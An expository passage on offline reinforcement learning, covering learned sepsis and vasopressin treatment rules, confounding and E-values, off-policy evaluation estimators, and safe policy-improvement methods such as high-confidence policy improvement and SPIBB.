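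Komorowski and colleagues also checked their model by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The model predicted mortality of 22.47 per cent, and actual mortality was 22.5 per cent. The confounded values in the worked example would pass this check too. The doctors treated half of the patients, so the model would predict a survival rate halfway between 67 and 80 per cent, or 73.5 per cent, which was the actual rate. Passing the check is therefore little evidence that a model can predict the results of a policy that treats different patients.

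The reply addresses the choice of reward by citing trials in which improving short-term measures such as blood pressure or urine output led to worse survival. Survival is closer to what patients want, and Jeter and colleagues' preference for short-term goals has a real drawback. The two sides differ less on safety than the tone of the exchange suggests, since Komorowski and colleagues describe the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and call for prospective testing.

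Some later tests have shown sepsis advice from AI to doctors instead of using it on patients. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied whether clinicians accept such advice, and describes the effect of treatment on an individual sepsis patient as "largely unknowable". *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) had critical-care physicians choose doses with AI advice, and scored their choices against experts' ratings. Such experiments can show how advice changes decisions, but not whether patients would live longer, because the experts may also be wrong about that.

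### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and it is unclear when doctors should add a second, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in JAMA, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for when to add vasopressin from hourly records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a clinician's review of the study, the algorithm was fitted Q-iteration.

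The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of the patients at the other hospitals, whereas doctors had started it in 31 per cent. The rule would also have started it when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. Patients had lower odds of dying in hospital when their treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Unlike the earlier comparisons of matched and unmatched patients, this one adjusts for recorded differences between patients from hour to hour, but many relevant facts were not recorded. The Bottom Line mentions heart ultrasound, response to fluid and how quickly colour returns to pressed skin. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control. They also suggest that early vasopressin may go with closer monitoring, which could itself improve outcomes. A hospital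 that adopted the rule without the closer monitoring would lose any benefit that came from it.

There is also little direct evidence about the rule's exact timing, because only 14 per cent of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it started in the recommended hour. The rule had no single baseline to improve on, since doctors had started vasopressin in 47 per cent of the patients in one database and 20 per cent in another.

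The reward is also open to question. The Bottom Line reports that it gave 1 point for each hour of survival and subtracted 20 for death, with smaller bonuses for improvements such as a lower norepinephrine dose. Without those bonuses, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours scores 24, the same as a patient who dies there after 44 hours. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the patient who died scores slightly higher, 22.8 compared with 21.4.

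The mortality result partly avoids this objection because it counts deaths directly, but the reward still determined which rule the study tested. The results were no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted the reward's components equally or when they used two-hour time steps. The association with mortality also lost significance with a discount factor of 0.95.

Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician interviewed in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Results from randomised trials are less favourable than the study's own. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that trials have found no clearly best option after norepinephrine.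 However, those trials did not test a rule that adapts to each patient.

The effect on the kidneys is similarly uncertain. In the JAMA study, patients whose treatment matched the rule had about half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy. But *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk*, a 2026 study of early vasopressin in patients with cirrhosis, found no such benefit. The comparison is indirect because the 2026 study did not require patients to have sepsis.

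The VASSPR trial addresses timing more directly. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock trial*, it randomly assigns hospitals to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute and compares deaths within 28 days. It tests earlier vasopressin in general rather than the learned rule.

### What sensitivity analysis can establish

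Kalimouttou and colleagues tried to measure how much unrecorded causes could matter by calculating an E-value. This is how strongly an unrecorded cause would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result, if the two links were equally strong. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

Researchers first invert the ratio if it is below 1. When the outcome is common, as death is in septic shock, they often approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. Here the square root is 0.9, which inverts to 1.11 and gives an E-value of 1.46, as the study reports. At the end of the confidence interval closer to 1, the E-value is only about 1.27.

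An unrecorded cause could also explain the result with one link weaker than 1.46, if the other is stronger. Links of strengths a and b can together bias the risk ratio by up to a factor of ab/(a + b − 1). For example, a cause three times as common among patients whose treatment matched the rule could explain the result if it lowered the risk of death by a factor of 1.18.

An E-value cannot show whether a hidden cause exists. In the worked example, treatment appears to raise the risk of death from 20 to 33 per cent, a ratio of 1.65, which gives an E-value of 2.69. But severe cases were four times as common among treated patients, and severity made death at least six times as likely, so both links were stronger than 2.69. Judging an E-value requires some knowledge of the missing variables, or at least of how strong the same links are for the recorded ones.

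Much larger E-values can be misleading too. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated batch-learned treatment policies using a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. A standard analysis found a small improvement with an E-value of 4.70, and adding another component to the reward raised the E-value to 18.37. The paper warns that readers could take this for strong evidence, while its title describes the apparent improvement as confounding. The confidence interval for the first estimate began at 0.0001, so the estimate was barely statistically significant and the E-value at that end would be close to 1. An E-value also depends on the assumption that the reward, the time steps and the choice of patients are right.

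Researchers can test for bias directly by checking for an effect where none should exist. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested whether matching the learned rule was linked to dying in an odd-numbered hour instead of an even-numbered one, and found no clear link. But this test would probably find nothing even if unrecorded severity had confounded the main result, because severity affects whether patients die and there is no reason it should affect which kind of hour they die in. In a more informative test, they replaced the learned rule with a fixed rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began, and found no clear link with mortality.

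A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of results consistent with the records. In the worked example, nobody knows how the 500 treated patients would have done without treatment. If none of them would have survived, withholding treatment from everyone would give 40 per cent survival, and if all of them would have, it would give 90 per cent. By the same reasoning, treating everyone would give between 33.5 and 83.5 per cent. The ranges overlap, so the records alone cannot show which policy is better.

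Assuming a limit on how strongly severity could have influenced the doctors' choices would narrow both ranges, but the justification for that limit would have to come from outside the records. Alternatively, the hospital could collect new data by randomly assigning new patients to treatment or no treatment. With about 400 patients in total, it would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the true difference of 12.5 percentage points.

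## Estimating a policy's value before it is deployed

A trial with 400 patients takes time and money, so a hospital that has trained several policies cannot run one for each. It can first use its existing records to estimate what each policy would achieve. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, because the records come from a different policy than the one they want to evaluate.

### Why the algorithm's own Q-function is a poor test

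Both learning algorithms predict the value of the policy they produce. But they choose that policy because its predicted value is high, so the prediction includes any overestimates that influenced the choice. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect on simulated control tasks. They trained 256 policies per task, using three algorithms with various settings, and ran each policy for 100 episodes to find its actual value. The values from the algorithms' own Q-functions were too high on every task. On a task with a simulated humanoid, an algorithm called D4PG appeared to have produced the best policy but had actually produced the worst. Unlike the other two algorithms, D4PG does nothing to keep its policy close to the recorded actions.

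Testing the Q-function on transitions held out from training is a poor way to compare policies. The test measures the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between a transition's Q-value and its target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A small example shows the problem. Doctors choose between two drugs at the first of 20 steps. The patient then visibly improves or gets worse, and nothing else changes until the last step, when the reward is 1 if the patient improved and −1 if not. Drug A works in 60 per cent of patients and drug B in 40 per cent, so without discounting they are worth 0.2 and −0.2. Half of the recorded patients received drug A and half received drug B.

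| Q-function | Value of A | Value of B | Root mean squared error | Drug it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.219 | A |
| Zero at every step | 0 | 0 | 0.224 | Neither |
| Drugs swapped, otherwise exact | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.237 | B |
| Both drugs 0.6 too high, otherwise exact | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.257 | A |

The four scores are close together because most of each error comes from chance variation in the patient's outcome, which no Q-function can predict. The Q-function that favours the worse drug scores better than the one that ranks the drugs correctly but overvalues both. Held-out records also have the same gaps in coverage as the training records.

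Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used predicted values and held-out errors to rank 96 policies that fitted Q-iteration had learned for simulated sepsis patients. They compared each ranking with the true ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. Both correlations were below 0.3 in absolute value.

### Reweighting recorded episodes

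Importance sampling does not use a Q-function at all. It averages the returns of recorded episodes, counting an episode more heavily if the new policy would be more likely to produce its actions. For n episodes with returns $G_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},$$

where π is the new policy and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy. The chances of moving from state to state are the same under both policies, so they cancel and nobody has to model them.

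The estimate is unbiased under three assumptions. The user must know the behaviour policy's probabilities, which a hospital has to estimate from its records. There must be no hidden cause that influenced both the actions and the outcomes. Finally, the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking every action the new policy might take.

Even when these assumptions hold, the estimate can be useless. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by coin toss at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the same action in a given state. On average, the new policy's actions match those in one of every 2²⁰ (1,048,576) recorded episodes. A matching episode has a weight of 1,048,576, and all others have a weight of zero. With 10,000 episodes, there is about a 1 per cent chance of any match. If the new policy earns a total reward of 1 in every episode, the estimate is 0 for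 about 99 per cent of datasets and about 105 for nearly all the rest. The estimates average 1 across datasets, but the hospital has only one dataset. It would need about 105 million episodes to expect 100 matches.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns. In the example, it is 1 if any episode agrees and undefined if none does. The estimate is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the number of episodes grows.

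The weights can also be applied to each reward separately. A reward at the fifth step is multiplied by only the first five ratios, because later actions cannot affect it. One episode in 32 matches the policy's actions for those five steps. This per-decision version does not help if the only reward is for survival at the end.

Another common fix is to evaluate a slightly randomised version of the policy, for example one that departs from its preferred action 1 per cent of the time. Every episode then has a nonzero weight. But in the coin-toss example this lowers the average squared weight only from 1,048,576 to about 703,000, so the estimate is almost as unstable as before.

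When the behaviour policy never takes an action that the new policy needs, the estimate can be badly wrong without looking unstable. Consider the courier's recommended policy of driving sound vans and servicing worn ones, over two quarters starting with a sound van. Suppose the fleet drives a sound van 90 per cent of the time and, as before, never services a worn one. Any episode in which the van becomes worn and the fleet drives it has zero weight, because the new policy would service it. The only episodes that count are those in which the van stayed sound and earned 12 in both quarters, so weighted importance sampling gives 12 + 0.8 × 12 = 21.6. The policy's true value is 19.2 if servicing a worn van costs nothing extra and 15.6 if it costs 18. Never servicing is worth 20 over the same two quarters, so the estimate makes the new policy look better when it is worse in both cases.

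The average of the weights can reveal this problem. It should be about 1, because the weights only redistribute probability from one set of episodes to another. Here it is 0.75, because a quarter of the episodes the new policy would produce are of a kind missing from the records. Weighted importance sampling divides by the average weight, so its estimate does not show the shortfall.

### Effective sample size

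A user can also check how many episodes the estimate really depends on. The usual measure, the effective sample size, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals n, the number of episodes, if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single episode has all the weight. In large samples it is roughly n divided by the average squared weight. The following figures are for 10,000 episodes of 20 coin tosses, with a new policy that prefers one action in each state.

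| Chance that the new policy takes its preferred action | Average squared weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 4,560 |
| 70% | 19.5 | 514 |
| 80% | 469 | 21 |
| 90% | 19,800 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1,048,576 | 0.01 |

A modest change of policy is therefore much easier to evaluate than a complete one. The last two figures are below 1, which the formula can't give for actual weights. They mean that episodes that should carry much of the weight will usually be missing from the data, so the effective sample size computed from the data would be misleadingly high.

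In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found that, on average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight. They used records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, divided into four-hour intervals, with 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They learned a policy from 80 per cent of the patients and evaluated it on the rest, repeating this for 50 random divisions of the data.

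Gottesman and colleagues call this count of patients the "effective sample size", and the formula above can never give a larger number. If one of the 25 had ten times the weight of each of the others, the formula would give about 9. The 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 intervals (about 15 hours) compared with 13 intervals (52 hours) in the full data. The longer a patient stays, the more of the doctors' decisions have to match the policy's. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state would have given weight to only 167 patients.

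The value estimates were correspondingly poor. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95 per interval, so every true value lay between −100 and 100. The unweighted estimates were outside this range by many orders of magnitude. The estimate from a model fitted to the training data was about 70 for the learned policy, which was within the range but still implausible. If every patient survived and the average stay was unchanged, the value would be only 100 × 0.95¹³, or 51. A value of 70 would also require stays about half as long.

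A weighted estimator that used the same model gave the learned policy a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. When Gottesman and colleagues used weights without the model, that advantage disappeared, and never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. As in the dispute over the AI Clinician, the untreated patients were healthier to begin with.

Gottesman and colleagues also examined a simpler kind of evidence, plots of mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses. Mortality was lowest where the learned policy's doses matched the actual ones, but this is weak evidence for the policy because the plots for random doses and for no treatment looked similar. With vasopressors, they could not tell the three apart. They recommend that researchers always inspect the weights and evaluate policies that stay close to medical practice and allow more than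 one action in each state.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation, the version of fitted Q-iteration for a fixed policy, avoids the product of ratios. Its target for each transition averages the next Q-value over the policy's own actions:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s'_i)\, \hat Q_{k-1}(s'_i, a').$$

After the last round, the average of $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a)$ over the recorded starting states is the estimated value.

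Fitted Q-evaluation can use transitions from episodes in which only some of the actions match the policy's. If the reward at each of the 20 steps depended only on the step and the current action, 10,000 episodes with actions chosen by coin toss would supply about 5,000 records of each action at each step. It could then estimate the policy's value accurately, even though probably no episode would match the policy at all 20 steps, as importance sampling requires.

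Like the learning algorithms, this method still needs a complete state, a suitable function class and good data coverage. For the courier, it would return the same 50 that fitted Q-iteration predicted.

The evaluation method does not take a maximum over actions, so it does not itself select estimates that are too high by chance. But it can repeat the learner's overestimates if it uses the same records as the learner. In the example with twenty rare actions, it would give the best-looking action the same inflated value.

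Paine and colleagues reused the training data for fitted Q-evaluation, which still reduced the overestimation considerably. A plausible reason is that a newly trained network makes different errors from the network that guided the policy. However, D4PG's values for the humanoid remained much too high.

### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts with a Q-function, usually from fitted Q-evaluation, and uses importance weights to correct its errors. Let $w_{i,t}$ be the product of the ratios in episode i up to step t, with steps counted from 0, and let $\hat V(s)$ be the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the new policy's actions. The estimate is

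$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V(s_{i,0}) + \sum_{t}\gamma^t w_{i,t}\left(r_{i,t} + \gamma \hat V(s_{i,t+1}) - \hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\right)\right].$$

The weighted sum uses the recorded Bellman errors to estimate the gap between predicted and true value, and removes it.

Suppose that in a one-step problem the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by coin toss, and the new policy always takes the first. That action is worth 0.6, but the Q-function estimates 0.9. The first action appears in half the records, each with a weight of 2, and its reward is on average 0.3 below the Q-value. The correction is 0.5 × 2 × (−0.3) = −0.3, which lowers the estimate to the correct value of 0.6. If the Q-function had been right and the weights wrong, the differences would have averaged zero, so the estimate would still have been correct on average. The estimator is called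 doubly robust because either part can make up for errors in the other.

The estimator loses this protection when both parts are wrong, which can happen when a hospital has to estimate the probabilities of its doctors' choices and fit the Q-function from the same limited data. It also still uses the large weights. Even an exact Q-function doesn't remove random variation in the next state, and over many steps the weights multiply that variation. A weighted version divides the weights by their sum at each step, which makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias.

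### What comparisons of estimators have found

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, from small graphs to an Atari racing game. They varied the amount of data, the length of the episodes, the randomness of the environment and the difference between the policies. In each condition they ran every method ten times and compared its estimates with the average of 10,000 runs of the policy. They counted how often each method's error was within 10 per cent of the lowest.

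| Method | Share of conditions near the top |
|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q-evaluation | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 23.7% |
| Estimated ratios of state frequencies | 19.0% |
| MAGIC with a multi-step Q-estimate | 17.3% |
| Multi-step Q-estimate | 15.0% |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 4.7% |

MAGIC, a relative of the doubly robust estimator, uses importance weights for part of an episode and the Q-function for the rest. Voloshin and colleagues found that no method was near the top in more than 30 per cent of conditions, and they conclude that there is no clear winner. Combined methods did best when the function class was badly wrong. Fitted Q-evaluation alone was often better with random environments, long episodes or an unknown behaviour policy.

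Two tests started from short episodes and similar old and new policies. One made the episodes longer and the other made the policies more different, by amounts that produced the same overall mismatch. Errors grew about tenfold with the longer episodes and a hundredfold with the more different policies. In the racing game, whose episodes last 1,000 steps, no regression-based method clearly beat averaging the recorded returns, which estimates only the old policy's value.

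In 2021, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues published a larger test suite for deep off-policy evaluation. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it includes versions of each policy saved at different stages of training and compares six kinds of estimator. It scores the estimators on how well they choose among policies as well as how accurately they estimate values. Tang and Wiens report that fitted Q-evaluation consistently did best in that comparison, while the results of importance sampling and fitted models varied from task to task.

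Tang and Wiens found the same order in their own test with sepsis patients. Their simulator chose among eight treatments at random to produce 10,000 training episodes and 10,000 for evaluation, each up to 20 steps long. Averaged over ten repetitions, the rank correlations with the policies' true values were:

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
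| Fitted model of the patients | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, with fitted Q-evaluation | 0.64 |

The doubly robust estimator did worse than either of the methods it combines. The policy it rated highest was sometimes worth over 0.5 less than the best available, on a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival. The fitted model ranked the policies reasonably well even though it gave almost all of them values near zero, so a good ranking does not imply accurate values.

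These conditions were favourable because random treatment gives good coverage and the state omitted nothing. Tang and Wiens also tried evaluation data from a near-optimal policy, which is more like data from real doctors, and the choices were only slightly worse.

### Choosing among many trained policies

The 96 sepsis policies differed only in the size of the neural network, the speed at which its weights changed and the number of rounds. Somebody has to choose these settings, which are called hyperparameters. Gottesman and colleagues showed how much a minor choice can change the learned policy. They grouped patients' measurements into 100 states with a standard clustering method and learned a policy, then repeated this with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26 per cent of the time.

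Picking the policy with the highest estimated value causes the same selection bias as picking the action with the highest Q-value. If 96 policies are equally good and their estimates have independent errors, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average. The bias is smaller in practice, because estimates from the same records tend to be wrong in the same direction. An unbiased estimate of the chosen policy's value still requires a third set of records, used neither to train the policies nor to choose among them.

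Tang and Wiens also consider how much computation it takes to choose a policy. Weighted importance sampling needs only one model of the behaviour policy for all the candidates. Fitted Q-evaluation needs a separate series of regressions for each candidate, or 1,920 regressions for 96 policies at 20 rounds each. They therefore used importance sampling to reduce the 96 candidates to 24 and applied fitted Q-evaluation only to those. The chosen policies were at least as good as those chosen by applying fitted Q-evaluation to all 96, with about a quarter of the regressions. With only 500 evaluation episodes, however, the importance sampling stage became less reliable.

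Paine and colleagues found that the choice of learning algorithm affects how easy the policies are to rank. Fitted Q-evaluation achieved rank correlations above 0.9 on most tasks for two algorithms that stay close to the recorded actions, but the correlation remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks.

They also tested an alternative from *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019), which checks whether a Q-function gives higher values to the actions in successful episodes than to recorded actions in general. This method needs neither importance weights nor a model, but it ranked the policies less accurately than the estimated value from the starting states did.

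Fitted Q-evaluation has its own hyperparameters, and Paine and colleagues consider how to choose them an open problem. Researchers are still working on it, for example in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026).

### Tuning in the real environment

Most published studies avoid this problem by testing the policies directly. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, point out that many studies of batch learning choose hyperparameters by running the learned policies in the simulator, often without reporting how many runs they used. The score then depends on the amount of tuning as well as the algorithm.

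Jackson and colleagues therefore proposed a test that counts the episodes used to choose a policy. They trained policies with randomly chosen hyperparameters and gave a selection procedure eight of these policies at a time. The procedure ran one policy for one episode, recorded its return and then selected which to run next. The score was the true average return of the policy that looked best after a given number of episodes.

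No algorithm did consistently well across the nine datasets. The two strongest were ReBRAC, which led on five datasets, and IQL, which led on four, in each case for at least some number of trials. Three algorithms that learn a model of the environment did worse than simple imitation on every dataset that did not involve walking or running robots. They had originally been tested only on such robots.

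A few trials can even make the choice of policy worse. On one dataset, some policies had a lower average return than the best ones but a higher maximum return. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. For example, one policy might always earn 80, while each of three distractors earns 100 half the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 70. After one trial of each, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one distractor has earned 100, in which case a user who picks the highest return will choose a distractor. A random choice would pick a distractor 75 per cent of the time.

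*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for allocating real trials more carefully. The method trains several candidate policies offline, then repeatedly selects one for further training and testing on the real system. It bases each selection on the recent trend in each candidate's results, projected forward, plus an allowance for uncertainty so that it does not abandon a promising candidate too early. This may save trials, but it still involves running policies on the real system that nobody has shown to be safe.

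*High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) avoids dividing the records. It trains a neural network on all the data and corrects the network's predictions for the fact that each outcome was also used in training. The corrected predictions are used to decide when to stop training and to estimate the policy's value. The method applies to single decisions, not sequences. It also assumes that the behaviour probabilities are known and that the policy was fixed in advance, so it does not cover a policy learned from the same records.

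For sequences of decisions, the evidence favours ranking policies by fitted Q-evaluation on separate records and using importance weights to check how well the data support the result. This evidence comes mostly from simulators, because outside them researchers can rarely find out the true values of many policies.

### What an evaluation can establish

An estimate of a policy's value needs a confidence interval. If 20 of the 25 sepsis patients with nonzero weight survived, and those 25 were weighted equally, the estimated survival rate would be 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 61 to 91 per cent. Since 79 per cent of all the patients in those records survived, the learned policy could be much better or much worse than the doctors. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either way would take about 250 patients with nonzero weight, which means about 38,000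 test patients if the proportion with nonzero weight stayed the same.

The choice of estimator affects whether a lower limit can show that a learned policy is better than the behaviour policy. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) reports lower limits on the value of policies learned on a simulated mountain-car problem, using 20 of every 300 episodes for training and 280 for evaluation. Two of the three learning algorithms produced policies that were better than the behaviour policy. The limits from a fitted model and from the weighted doubly robust method showed this improvement, but those from weighted importance sampling never did.

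An interval from a fitted model or fitted Q-evaluation normally covers only the error from a limited number of records. If the function class is wrong or the doctors acted on information that was not recorded, more data can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. An honest report therefore gives the interval together with its assumptions: which actions the data cover, how the user obtained the behaviour probabilities, what the state is supposed to contain, and whether the system has changed since the data were collected. It also gives the effective sample size and the number of policies compared.

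Sometimes the only valid conclusion is that the data are insufficient to estimate a policy's value. The courier gains by switching only if servicing a worn van costs less than 12 on top of the lost quarter, and the fleet has no record of servicing a worn van.

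## Algorithms that keep the baseline unless an improvement is supported

If the records cannot show that a new policy is better, it is sensible to keep the baseline. Some algorithms do this automatically. One approach tests a policy from any learning algorithm on separate records before accepting it. Another restricts the learning algorithm so that its policy departs from the baseline only where there are enough records.

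### Proposing one policy and testing it

Thomas and colleagues took the testing approach in the same work that defined a safe algorithm. With the bound ρ₋ and the error probability δ from that definition, high-confidence policy improvement has four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
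3. Apply importance sampling to the test set to compute a lower limit on the candidate's value, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if this limit is at least ρ₋. Otherwise return "no solution found" and keep the baseline.

Any batch learner can produce the candidate policy, and Thomas and colleagues name least-squares policy iteration and fitted Q-iteration as examples. The guarantee holds even if the learner badly overestimates its policy's value, because the test doesn't use the learner's Q-function and is run on records that were not used for training. But a greedy policy is likely to fail the test, since few recorded episodes match its actions over many steps. Thomas and colleagues therefore use the training set to predict the lower limit that the test set will give, and pick the policy with the highest estimated value among those they expect to pass.

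The test set can be used for only one candidate, because testing two can raise the chance of accepting a bad policy to 2δ. This happens when two bad policies can each pass by luck, but never on the same dataset. With δ at 0.05 and independent tests, the chance of accepting at least one is 9.75 per cent for two bad policies and 64 per cent for twenty. Testing each of two policies at 0.025 would keep the total to at most 0.05, but each would need stronger evidence to pass.

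*SNPL* (2025) describes a way to choose and test policies on the same records. It first narrows the candidates using a method that depends only weakly on the particular dataset, then corrects the lower limits for this selection. It returns the policy with the highest estimated value among those that still qualify, or the baseline if none does. The narrowing step cannot use a fixed cut-off because the correction requires a more stable selection.

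### Three ways to compute the lower limit

Weighted returns are hard to bound because a few of them can be enormous. The strictest of the three methods that Thomas and colleagues compare uses a concentration inequality, a formula that bounds how far an average can differ from its expected value by chance. The method scales the returns so that none is negative, then caps every weighted return at a chosen level before averaging. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower limit on the capped average also holds for the original one.

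The other two methods give tighter limits but make an extra assumption. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that uses either of them "semi-safe". To compare the error rates, they ran 100,000 trials, computing 95 per cent lower limits for samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers from a distribution with a long upper tail.

| Method | Extra assumption | How often the limit was too high (5% allowed) |
|---|---|---|
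| Concentration inequality | None | Never |
| Student's t-test | The average weighted return has a normal distribution | Rarely in small samples, approaching 5% in large ones |
| Statistical resampling (BCa) | Resampling the records shows how much the average varies by chance | About 5% at every sample size |

If the behaviour policy never takes an action the candidate needs, ordinary importance sampling underestimates the candidate's value, which makes the test stricter. The weighted importance sampling estimate for the courier's recommended policy was 21.6 over two quarters, more than the 20 from never servicing. If the lowest possible return is 0, the ordinary estimate is 0.75 × 21.6 = 16.2, and the recommended policy would fail the test because the missing 25% of episodes count as earning nothing.

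### Results on Mountain Car

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated problem similar to the hill-car test of fitted Q-iteration. They set ρ₋ to an estimate of the initial policy's value and δ to 0.05. With the strict bound, the method made no change in any of 100 trials when it had 50 recorded episodes, but produced a safe improvement when it had 900. The other two bounds needed fewer episodes, and with 5,000 all three led to an optimal policy.

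Cross-validation reduced the 900 episodes to 400. The cross-validated version mixes the candidate with the baseline and uses the training set to choose the proportions. In an equal mixture, an action that the baseline takes 40 per cent of the time can have a probability of between 20 and 70 per cent. Limiting how far the mixture can move from the baseline prevents the search from choosing a policy that looks excellent on a small training set but fails the test.

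Thomas and colleagues measured error rates with a version of their algorithm that repeatedly collects new episodes and looks for further improvements. On Mountain Car, it wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6 per cent of the time with each bound, although 5 per cent was allowed. It made no errors on a small grid or in a simulation of online advertising. Because this version reuses old test episodes, its guarantee holds strictly only until the policy first changes. The low error rates are encouraging, but they suggest that the tests required more data than necessary.

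### Copying the baseline where records are few

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) needs no separate test. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline. Laroche and colleagues count how often each action appears in each state and choose a threshold N. If an action has fewer than N records in a state, the new policy takes it there exactly as often as the baseline does. The learner gives all the remaining probability to the other action with the highest estimated value.

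Fitted Q-iteration needs only a change to its target. If $R(s')$ is the set of rarely recorded actions in the next state and $p(s')$ is the total probability that the baseline gives to the other actions, the target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \left[ \sum_{a' \in R(s')} \pi_b(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a') \;+\; p(s') \max_{a' \notin R(s')} \hat Q(s',a') \right],$$

where $\pi_b$ is the baseline. The maximum therefore never selects a rarely recorded action.

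In the one-state example, each of the twenty rare actions has only two records. With a threshold of 10, the new policy cannot take any of them more often than the baseline, which never takes them. The policy therefore stays the same, whereas plain batch learning almost always switches to a worse action. If each rare action had ten records, all twenty would be eligible at this threshold and a wrong switch would again be likely, so the threshold would need to be higher. Unlike BCQ's rule for discrete actions, a threshold of 50 would allow a better action with 50 records, however common the baseline's action is.

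Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{the gain predicted by the estimated model},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. The proof assumes a finite number of states, a known baseline and data collected with that baseline. It allows some actions to have few records, or even none, because the policy does not change how often it takes them.

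### How baseline bootstrapping performed

In their main test, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets from a grid of 25 squares with four actions. The baseline policy had a value of 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. Plain batch learning beat the baseline on average, but its worst 1 per cent of runs averaged far below the baseline, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that each had only one or two records, and the learner relied on the few records that happened to show good results. SPIBB stayed safe, except that its strict version failed slightly with a low threshold and ten episodes.

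High-confidence policy improvement was also nearly safe in this test, but it was more cautious on small datasets. Laroche and colleagues reported its results with δ set to 0.9, which performed best but allows the method to return a bad policy up to nine times in ten. The comparison therefore does not show how well the method works at the usual δ of 0.05.

On randomly generated problems with 50 states, the safety of each method depended heavily on the quality of the baseline. When the baseline was only slightly better than random, plain batch learning was among the safest methods, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was close to optimal, only SPIBB was safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs. Even SPIBB could perform worse than the baseline in this case, by about half of the small gap between the baseline and the optimal policy. The theorem permits a loss of this size.

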